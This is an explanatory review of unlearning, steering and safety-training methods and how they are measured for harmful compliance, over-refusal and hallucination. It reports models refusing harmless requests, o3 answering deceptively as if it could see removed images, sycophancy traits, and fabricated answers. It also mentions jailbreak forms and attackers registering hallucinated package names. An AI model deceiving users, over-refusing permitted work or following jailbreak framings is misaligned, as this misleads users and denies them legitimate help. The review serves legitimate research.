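Machine unlearning aims to remove something a model has learned, such as how to make a pathogen or where somebody lives. Under the strict definition in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a developer picks a set of training examples to forget, and the unlearned model should be close to indistinguishable from one retrained without them. Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, so researchers fine-tune the existing model instead. Many also use "unlearning" for any method that stops a model from producing the material.

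Gradient ascent is a common starting point, but it often badly damages the model. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to a one-billion-parameter Llama model using TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the unlearned model wrote "always" over and over. This counted as perfect forgetting on the standard measures because the response had nothing in common with the original answer.

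*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a gentler loss, known as NPO. It takes the DPO loss and drops the preferred answer, leaving

L_NPO = (2/β) · log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. At the start of training the ratio is 1, and NPO lowers the answer's probability as strongly as gradient ascent does. With β at 0.1, this effect falls to about 40% of its initial strength once the answer is a millionth as likely as before. A 20-token answer becomes that unlikely if each token becomes half as likely.

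NPO suppresses hazardous knowledge but also lowers scores on general knowledge. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, it cut a 7-billion-parameter model's biology score from 64% to 27% and its cybersecurity score from 45% to 30%, where guessing would give 25%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58% to 44%. RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal states on hazardous text, cut the biology score to 29% and the cybersecurity score to 27%, while MMLU fell only to 55%.

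On these tests, random guessing counts as success. A model that confidently picks the wrong option scores as well as one that has no idea, so a developer can't tell from a low WMDP score whether the model would admit ignorance or invent a procedure if asked an open-ended question.

### What unlearned models say instead

When an unwanted answer is trained away, its probability sometimes moves to a paraphrase. Li and colleagues asked a model which language an invented author writes in. The original answer was a sentence explaining that she writes in English to reach a global audience. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) reduced the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model then answered, "She mainly writes in English." Across the benchmark, answers after NPO stayed much closer in meaning to the originals than a retrained model's answers did. Li and colleagues got better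 results by also penalising the answers that the model itself was most confident in, since the probability would otherwise move to those.

In other cases, the model makes up a different answer. *Confess What You Know* (2026) tested several unlearned models on one question about the same author. The original answer was that she belongs to the LGBTQ+ community. Some models repeated this fact, one trained with a version of the paper's own method that lacked a component gave a wrong attribute instead, and only the one trained with the full method expressed uncertainty. A single question is little evidence of how often each outcome occurs, but it shows that closely related training methods can produce all three. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) separately scores recall, plausible falsehoods and hallucination, which it defines as unrelated or incoherent content. It found that recall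 and hallucination move in opposite directions depending on how entangled the forgotten knowledge is with the model's other knowledge.

*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on another TOFU author, Evelyn Desmet, who was born in Brussels. With ULD, which suppresses the target words by subtracting a small helper model's scores, the model answered fluently that she was born in London. With NPO plus ordinary training on other data, it gave the single word "everybody".

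Tan and colleagues' own method, attention shifting, is meant to prevent fabrication by acting earlier in the computation. As a language model processes each token, it assigns attention weights to the previous tokens, which set how much each one contributes. The method finds the tokens that carry the fact by hiding each one and measuring how much the model's uncertainty changes. It multiplies their weights by 1 − λ, then rescales all the weights so they still add up to one. If a fact-bearing word has a weight of 0.6 and two neutral words have 0.3 and 0.1, setting λ to 0.9 changes the weights to about 0.13, 0.65 and 0.22. The freed weight goes to words that carry little information, whereas deleting an answer frees probability for rival answers.

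A small add-on of about 12 million parameters learns to reproduce these altered weights on the material the model should forget. A second loss term reinforces attention to the important words in the material it should keep.

After Tan and colleagues removed facts about five invented authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 judged that none of the model's answers about them revealed those facts or made up new ones. When the researchers rephrased the questions or added noise, 5% to 7% of the answers were hallucinations. Accuracy on other invented authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76, while accuracy on general knowledge fell from 0.83 to 0.80, a small drop compared with the other methods tested.

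The 0% figure somewhat overstates the method's success. When asked about Desmet's birthplace, the model answered "Nobody knows", which is close to abstention but strictly speaking false, because other people do know. In another example, the answer about an author's date of birth ended in garbled text. GPT-4 counted only coherent false statements as hallucinations, so it did not count this answer. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the facts may remain in the model, and that the method works less well on messy web text, where it is harder to tell which tokens carry the fact.

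### Is fabrication a failure of unlearning?

Yoon and colleagues argue that if a model loses the evidence for a fact, we should expect it to hallucinate about that fact, and that the right comparison is with a model that never saw the evidence. They accept that a developer may want the model to abstain, but they regard that as a separate policy decision.

The theory of hallucination in base models supports them. Kalai and colleagues' result implies that a model trained without somebody's birthday will tend to make one up, so a perfect unlearning method should reproduce that behaviour. Tan and colleagues' measurements also support them. On a score of similarity to a retrained model, which had never seen Desmet in its training data, ULD, the method that invented London, got 0.89 and attention shifting got 0.17.

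A false birthplace still misleads the user, even if a retrained model would also have been wrong, and a false statement about a real person could do more harm than the true one. Deleting knowledge and teaching a model to admit what it doesn't know are separate tasks, so a developer who wants both has to train for both and measure leaks and fabrications separately.

### Unlearning invented software packages

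Training is more promising when it targets the fabrication itself and a computer can recognise it. For example, models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register the invented name and upload malicious code under it, and anyone who later follows the same suggestion will install it.

Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, trained two DeepSeek-Coder models to stop inventing package names. They sampled answers to coding prompts and checked every package name against PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Their loss applies NPO to the tokens of invented names and ordinary SFT to the tokens of real names and all the surrounding text. They included the surrounding text because the models' coding had deteriorated badly in an early version that left it out. When a prompt stopped producing invented names,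 the model reworded it and training continued on the new version.

| | 7B model: invented names | 7B model: coding score | 16B model: invented names | 16B model: coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| NPO alone | 14.2% | 66.1 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| Full method | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

On one prompt about web frameworks, the smaller model initially recommended "wsgi" and "asgi", plausible names that were not real packages. During training, their probabilities fell towards zero, while those of two real packages, "uvicorn" and "wsgiref", rose from almost nothing to near certainty. The loss directed this shift by rewarding real names and penalizing invented ones. When Spracklen and colleagues removed either term, the smaller model still invented about 12% of its package names. In the larger model, the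 penalty accounted for most of the reduction in invented names, and the full method lowered coding ability by about four points.

The test was fairly narrow. The models were trained on 20 prompts, chosen because they provoked many invented names, and tested on 40 prompts that ChatGPT produced by rewording those 20. The results show that the models learned more than the exact wording, but not how they would do on unrelated programming tasks. The check also confirms only that a package exists, so training would reinforce an invented name that an attacker had already registered. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that few factual questions can be settled by checking an index.

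### Changing internal states during training

Methods that penalise outputs have to cover every phrasing of an unwanted answer, and they miss some paraphrases. Some researchers therefore train on the model's internal states, hoping that many phrasings share one internal pattern.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do this for harmful requests. They run harmful responses through a frozen copy of the model and through the model in training, and compare the hidden states h_old and h_new. On harmless conversations they keep the two close together. The loss is

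L = a · max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) + b · ‖h_old − h_new‖

with the first term calculated on harmful text and the second on harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the harmful states away from their old direction and then stops. Across a range of attacks designed to get past refusals, compliance with harmful requests fell by about 87% for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and about 90% for Llama 3 with 8 billion, while scores on general tests dropped by less than 1%.

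The loss doesn't specify what the model's harmful internal states should become, and a model that has begun a harmful answer often breaks off into nonsense. Nonsense is acceptable in place of bomb-making instructions, but it would be a poor response to a question the model can't answer, when it should tell the user "I don't know".

In *Persona Vectors*, published by Anthropic in 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues targeted hallucination more directly. They studied three main traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. To find a vector for hallucination, they prompted a model to make things up, then to be honest about what it didn't know, and subtracted the average internal state in the second case from the average in the first. Adding the vector to the model's states while it runs makes it fabricate more, and subtracting it makes it fabricate less.

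They then fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on datasets that encouraged bad behaviour or contained mistakes, for example in mathematics or medical advice. All three traits could grow, even when the data had no obvious connection to them. Subtracting a trait's vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also tended to lower MMLU scores.

Their alternative, preventative steering, looks backwards at first. It adds the hallucination vector during fine-tuning and removes it before the model goes into use:

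h ← h + αv, during training only

Suppose that fitting the data would normally shift the model's states by two units along v. If steering already supplies those two units during training, changing the parameters to produce the same shift does little to lower the loss, so training mostly doesn't make that change. When steering is removed after training, the model hallucinates less than it would after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that this method limited the traits with little loss on MMLU, although steering at a single layer was not always enough when the data strongly encouraged a trait.

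Preventative steering requires the developer to name the trait in advance and find a vector that captures it without affecting anything else. Such a vector may be hard to find, since Mahmoud and colleagues weakened a model's refusals when they steered it away from false answers. Preventative steering also only limits the growth of hallucination during fine-tuning, so a model that already made up birthdays will probably continue to.

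## How are the methods compared, and what do the comparisons show?

Researchers compare post-training methods by giving every trained model the same prompts and sorting the responses into categories, usually with a second language model but sometimes with a keyword search. A fair comparison needs to measure at least how often each model helps with harmful requests, declines harmless ones and states falsehoods, but few studies report all three.

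### Tests of harmful compliance and over-refusal

Tests of harmful compliance usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. HarmBench runs many automated attacks on the same set of harmful requests. StrongREJECT combines forbidden questions with known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses StrongREJECT's questions in seven forms, including the plain request and versions with the vowels removed or a role-play frame.

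SORRY-Bench, the benchmark on which Razin and colleagues unintentionally trained a model to refuse less often, has 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories of risk. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's own judge as a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,640 hand-labelled examples to tell fulfilment from refusal.

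Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest has 250 of them, similar to Lambert's question about killing a Linux process, plus 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench also measures over-refusal, and Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that it revealed large differences between model families.

### Tests of factual answers

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of short questions with one right answer, so a judge can mark each response as correct, wrong or abstained. According to the *AA-Omniscience* page from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, the original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

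Long answers are harder to mark because one response can contain dozens of claims. FActScore measures the share of supported claims in biographies that models write on request. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used one copy of its o3 model to list the claims in each response and a second copy to check them online in batches of ten.

A refusal contains no false claims, so a program that calculates FActScore can count it as fully supported. A model that declined to write half of the biographies could score higher than one that wrote them all with an occasional wrong date. Another of OpenAI's measures, the share of responses with at least one major error, has the same weakness. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving refusals out of the score and reporting separately how often the model answered.

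HalluLens includes a test of false refusal, which measures how often a model declines to answer questions generated from Wikipedia, text it has presumably seen in training. Nahar and colleagues cite a result from one HalluLens task, where Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted but refused 57% of the answerable ones.

### How the choice of rate changes the ranking

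Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 factual questions. Model A gets 570 right, gets 370 wrong, and abstains on 60. Model B gets 450 right, gets 150 wrong, and abstains on 400. The numbers are invented, but Model A's are realistic. Artificial Analysis reported 57% accuracy and a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5 on the original AA-Omniscience, which implies that it answered about 37% of the questions incorrectly.

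| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (correct answers as a share of all questions) | 57% | 45% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 37% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 39% | 25% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 86% | 27% |
| Net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) | 20 | 30 |
| F-score | 59% | 56% |

SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempts that are correct. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives it as 2c/(2 − r), where c is the accuracy and r is the share of questions the model declines. For Model A, that is 1.14/1.94, or 59%.

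Model A has higher accuracy and a higher F-score, while Model B has a better net score and lower hallucination rates on all three measures. A's hallucination rate is about 1.6 times B's when measured as a share of attempts, but more than three times B's when measured as a share of questions not answered correctly. A claim that one model "hallucinates three times as often" as another may therefore depend on which rate the writer chose.

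The better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, B scores 300 and A scores 200. If it does less than about 55% as much harm as a right answer does good, as it might in a pub quiz, A scores higher. B is the better choice when wrong answers do more harm than that, such as when a nurse is checking a dose.

People don't necessarily judge answers by their accuracy. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 participants a mix of correct answers, fabricated answers and refusals. The participants rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the correct ones but still more satisfying than refusals. Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

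Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it did not answer correctly. This rate can mislead if read alone. A model with 990 right answers and 10 wrong ones would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while a model that got 10 right and declined the other 990 would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate on the original version of the benchmark, at 1%. Such a small model can answer very few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined nearly all the rest.

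### Does a model abstain on the right questions?

The rates above don't measure how well Model B chose which 400 questions to decline. One way to find out is to make it answer them. If it got 75% right, the same as on the questions it attempted, its abstentions would be no better than random, and it would have given up 300 correct answers. If it got only 10% right, it would have given up 40 correct answers and avoided 360 wrong ones.

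Pan and colleagues built on this idea with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing each question and its probability of getting that question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means that refusals are unrelated to errors. These probabilities can't be observed in a single run, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two runs. The model may decline questions in the first run, and it has to answer those questions in the second. The estimate also assumes that the two probabilities are linked by a Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other.

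Different instructions were then used to make the same models more or less cautious on SimpleQA. This changed the F-score by up to 70%, although the models' knowledge had not changed. For the five models with detailed results, the average absolute change on a normalised scale was 0.54 for the F-score and 0.18 for the Refusal Index. The index is therefore much steadier, although it still changed by 0.42 for Gemma 3 12B. Model family predicted the index better than size did, which suggests that training affects it, but model families differ in both pretraining and post-training.

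### SFT, reasoning and ORPO on three open models

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each: plain SFT, SFT on examples that include a chain of reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, which adds a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss. They measured over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts, and harmful compliance on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

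| Model and test | Base | Plain SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: WildJailbreak | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: StrongREJECT | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: over-refusal | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B: WildJailbreak | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B: StrongREJECT | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B: over-refusal | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
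| Qwen3 8B: WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3 8B: StrongREJECT | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B: over-refusal | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Plain SFT led to the most over-refusal in all three models and left them easier to attack than ORPO did. The choice between ORPO and reasoning is less clear. ORPO gave the strongest protection, but Gemma refused 32% of the harmless prompts after ORPO, compared with less than 1% after training with reasoning. However, the Gemma model trained with reasoning also complied with 39% of the WildJailbreak requests.

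ORPO's advantage may come partly from its training data. Both versions of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on a separate set of 11,179 prompts, which they built by matching the safety prompts to BeaverTails, the safety dataset those prompts came from. The over-refusal figures also depend on a search for set phrases, which can miss unusually worded refusals.

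The study did not measure hallucination. It included 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, but these show only whether a model picks the right option, not whether it would invent an answer or abstain if given no options.

### Offline and online methods on one model

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared more methods on an older model, LLaMA-7B. They tested PPO, an online method in which the model generates new answers during training, and DPO, ORPO and KTO, offline methods that learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer instead of a pair of answers. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training.

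The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered instead of refusing. The first column is for requests similar to those in training, and the other two are for unfamiliar datasets.

| Method | Familiar requests | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0 | 45.3 | 73.9 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
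| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |

DPO, an offline method, and PPO, an online one, did best on unfamiliar requests, so this comparison doesn't show that either type of training is generally better. ORPO did worst of the four preference methods, but it gave the strongest protection in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different models, data and starting points, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't test DPO or PPO, so neither result shows that ORPO is generally the best or worst method.

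SFT's poor results here are weak evidence about SFT as a method, because its training data contained only ordinary instructions, while the models trained with preference methods also learned from safety examples. Janiak and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of adding safety preferences, but it didn't test how well SFT would have worked with refusals in its data.

The trained models usually refused under 2% of harmless prompts, far below the 32% to 34% that Nguyen and colleagues measured after ORPO. The gap is probably because these prompts were ordinary instructions, not prompts that resemble harmful ones. False refusals also depend on how strongly a method changes the model. When Janiak and colleagues let PPO move the model too far from its starting point, false refusals rose steeply, so they set the KL penalty high enough to prevent this. A developer who set it lower might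 have concluded that PPO causes over-refusal.

Janiak and colleagues measured factuality in two ways. For ordinary instructions, a larger Llama model judged whether each answer was at least as accurate and complete as a reference answer. For summaries of online posts, a classifier checked for claims that the post didn't support, which is a direct test of faithfulness. All the methods performed similarly on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones DPO and KTO did best and SFT did worst.

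The first measure is only a rough guide to hallucination. A long answer can score well for completeness despite containing a false detail, and the DPO model tended to write long answers. The judge also agreed with people on factuality only 78% of the time, compared with 98% on whether the model had answered a harmful request. Neither measure tests whether a model would abstain from a question it can't answer correctly, so the study can't determine which method makes models more likely to do so.

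### When judges and benchmarks disagree

Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied the effects of fine-tuning a post-trained model for another purpose. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on harmless data, such as school mathematics and general instructions, and then tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. For the models trained on general instructions, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, was used to check whether each response was harmful, and the SORRY-Bench judge to check whether the model had complied.

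The two judges' results sometimes conflicted within the same training run. As training went on, the smallest model's harmfulness fell while its compliance rose. Both can be true because a response to a question about making a weapon could explain the legal and physical dangers without giving instructions, which SORRY-Bench's judge might count as compliance and Llama Guard as safe. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates for this reason. Training only against the compliance judge could therefore discourage careful, useful answers.

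Changing the benchmark could also reverse a conclusion. After training on school mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model became less harmful on SORRY-Bench but more harmful on a set of clearly malicious requests from BeaverTails.

Judges can fail when a model's responses stop making sense. One Qwen model, trained on multiple-choice science questions, began to answer safety questions with single characters. Llama Guard marked many of these responses as unsafe, even though a response such as "C" contains nothing harmful. In the version of this model with the best science score, measured harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%. Nguyen and colleagues also used Llama Guard to measure attack success, so small differences in their table may be unreliable.

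Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy on the tasks they trained for, but not hallucination. Of the three comparisons, only the one by Janiak and colleagues tested for false or unsupported statements.

### Results for OpenAI's deployed models

OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, give more recent results. The GPT-5 card reports accuracy and hallucination rates on SimpleQA without web access. The hallucination rates match the figures OpenAI gives elsewhere for the share of all questions answered incorrectly. The last two columns below are calculated from the first two.

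| Model | Correct | Wrong, share of all | Wrong, share of attempts | Wrong, share of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 54% | 93% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

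The ranking of these two models depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all questions or only of the questions answered. The tiny gpt-5-thinking-nano was wrong on a lower share of all questions than gpt-5-thinking, because it abstained on more than half of them. When it did answer, it was wrong 74% of the time, compared with 42% for the larger model. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the error rate among answered questions.

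On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking was only slightly better than its predecessor o3, but it improved far more on long answers. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on, 78% fewer of its responses contained a major factual error. It also made less than a fifth as many factual errors on LongFact and FActScore, which also test detailed answers, with browsing on or off. Perhaps a model writing a long answer can leave out details it is unsure of, while a SimpleQA question requires one particular fact. These results depend on an AI grader, and people agreed with a similar grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed.

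The card also covers questions that no model could answer. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9% of the time, for instance by answering as if they could see the chart. On AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable or badly posed questions, gpt-5-thinking abstained in only 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

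Later cards use harder prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that an updated Sol, released for ChatGPT in August, had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on three sets of difficult prompts, one of which covered medical, legal and financial topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations and also refused fewer harmless requests.

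Progress is clear across these releases, but the cards don't show how often ordinary users encounter hallucinations. OpenAI selects prompts on which models are likely to fail, so the error rates are higher than in normal use. Selecting conversations in which an earlier model made a mistake also favours new models somewhat, because a new model that is equally good but makes different mistakes would look better on a test containing only the earlier model's failures.

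### Current AA-Omniscience results

When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of only 4.8, and two others scored above zero. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version. In October 2026, the company launched a new version without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best net score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%.

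These figures imply that Fable 5.2 answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. It fails to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it is about 57% (12 of the 21 points). Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score is at most 64, because different settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places with 67, 65 and 64. Since Gemini gave so few wrong answers, that limit means it answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

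Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 79 right answers and about 12 wrong ones, while Gemini 4 Carbon gives at most about 66 right answers and at most four or five wrong ones. Fable is better for someone who can check the answers, but Gemini may be better otherwise. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, which again shows that a low rate doesn't require much knowledge.

Earlier releases in the Claude 5 series show that a model can become more accurate without getting better at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer. On the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 43 and an accuracy of 65%, which implies about 22% wrong answers. Fable 5.1 had the same net score but an accuracy of 67%, so it gained about as many wrong answers as right ones. The hallucination rate rose from about 63% for Fable 5 to about 73% for Fable 5.1.

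Some of Fable 5's scores include another model's answers, because Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to that model and Artificial Analysis counts its answers. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on Claude Opus 4.8 for roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. It also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, which a score that includes fallback answers would hide.

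### Why a new release can't be credited to one training method

A new model usually differs from the previous one in size, pretraining data and every stage of post-training. OpenAI describes changes to GPT-6 Astra ranging from the mix of pretraining data to how its answers were graded during reinforcement learning. For GPT-5, OpenAI trained models to browse better, make fewer errors when answering from memory and report when a task was impossible. Any of these changes could reduce false statements, and so could learning more facts. If a model learns the answers to half of the questions it used to get wrong, its wrong answers fall by half, even if it is no better at detecting which questions it can't answer.

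Some of the differences come from systems outside the model. OpenAI added safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol that block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cybersecurity activity as before, and it acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users. A user who is blocked may blame the model's training when a separate classifier made the decision.

OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change between releases. For example, the July GPT-5.6 report found slightly fewer errors and the August one roughly 60% fewer, but they tested different versions of Sol against different predecessors. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show what a month of further training achieved.

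To measure the effect of a single method, a developer has to train two copies of the same model that differ only in that method and test both for harmful compliance, over-refusal and hallucination. OpenAI ran controlled experiments on safe completions, one of the changes in GPT-5, but reported how the change affected safety and helpfulness, not hallucination.

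## Why does safety training make models refuse harmless requests?

Nguyen and colleagues used plain SFT to make three models refuse harmful requests, and all three also began to refuse many more harmless ones. Reasoning models have the same problem. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that two safety-training methods raised a 7-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other.

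Safety training probably makes models refuse harmless requests because a model uses the same parameters to respond to every prompt. An update that makes it refuse to help with a murder can therefore also change its response to a harmless question such as "How do I kill a Python process?" When Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) asked Llama 2 that question in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, it declined to explain "how to harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

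### How a refusal spreads from one prompt to another

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain this through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. Let x be the training prompt, y the first token of its refusal, x′ some other prompt, and z the raw scores that the model gives to every possible first token. After one small training step of size η on x,

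change in log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y), where K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) · ∇z(x)ᵀ

G measures how much the loss changes when the scores for x change slightly, and A converts changes in the scores for x′ into changes in log probability. K combines the gradients ∇z for the two prompts, which measure how much each prompt's scores change when each parameter changes slightly. If the same parameters affect both prompts in the same way, K is large and the refusal carries over to x′. If K is zero, training on x does not change the model's output probabilities for x′.

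In a toy model of this effect, each prompt has a refusal score, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a probability of refusing. The model has three parameters, one for the words "how do I kill", one for a human victim and one for computing. Training raises the score of the first prompt from −3 to 3.

| Prompt | Gradient | Similarity to the first prompt | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
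| How do I kill my neighbour? | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 5% | 95% |
| How do I kill a Python process? | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 5% | 50% |
| How do I install Python? | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 5% | 5% |

The second prompt is half as similar to the first as the first is to itself, so its score rises half as far.

Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in three base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Using 25 prompts of each kind, they estimated that K between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high and barely changed during training. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing a question about eliminating jobs at a company rose and fell with the probability of refusing one about "terminating people I don't like". The probability of refusing ordinary prompts, such as a question about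 hurricanes, reached about 10% for part of the training.

These estimates give only the overall size of K, which can't be negative. They show how strongly two prompts are linked, but not whether training on one pushes the other towards refusal. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, studied the direction. For a harmless look-alike, they define a margin m, the log probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A training step on harmful prompts with average gradient ḡ changes it by

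Δm ≈ η · (⟨g_refuse, ḡ⟩ − ⟨g_help, ḡ⟩)

where g_refuse and g_help are the gradients for training on each of the two answers. In a Llama 2 chat model, gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, so training on harmful prompts should push look-alikes towards refusal. The harmful prompts' gradients also pointed in much the same direction as one another, so their effects add up over many steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the repetitive wording of refusals.

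### Stock refusals

If repetitive wording matters, rewording the refusals should change how often they spread to harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this by training base models on the same 256 harmful requests with differently worded answers, alongside 1,024 ordinary instructions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column includes answers that helped only partly.

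| Answer to harmful requests in training | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 61% | 2% / 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 52% | 3% / 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 40% | 2% / 4% |
| Explanation only | 29% | 2% / 6% |
| Explanation naming the requested action | 20% | 4% / 5% |

A model trained on refusals that gave only an explanation, with no apology, still declined to help blow up a house, explaining that this is illegal and dangerous. But it gave instructions for blowing up a balloon. Opening every refusal with the same apology therefore seems to cause much of the over-refusal. Without the apology, the model complied with slightly more harmful requests on MaliciousInstruct. When Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, compliance rose slightly on both tests of harmful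 requests.

### Refusal triggers

Harmful training prompts also contain harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "refusal triggers" for harmless phrases that a model learns to associate with refusal. In its example, a user asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training pairs the refusal with the whole request, including "Can you help me" and the idea of creating a video.

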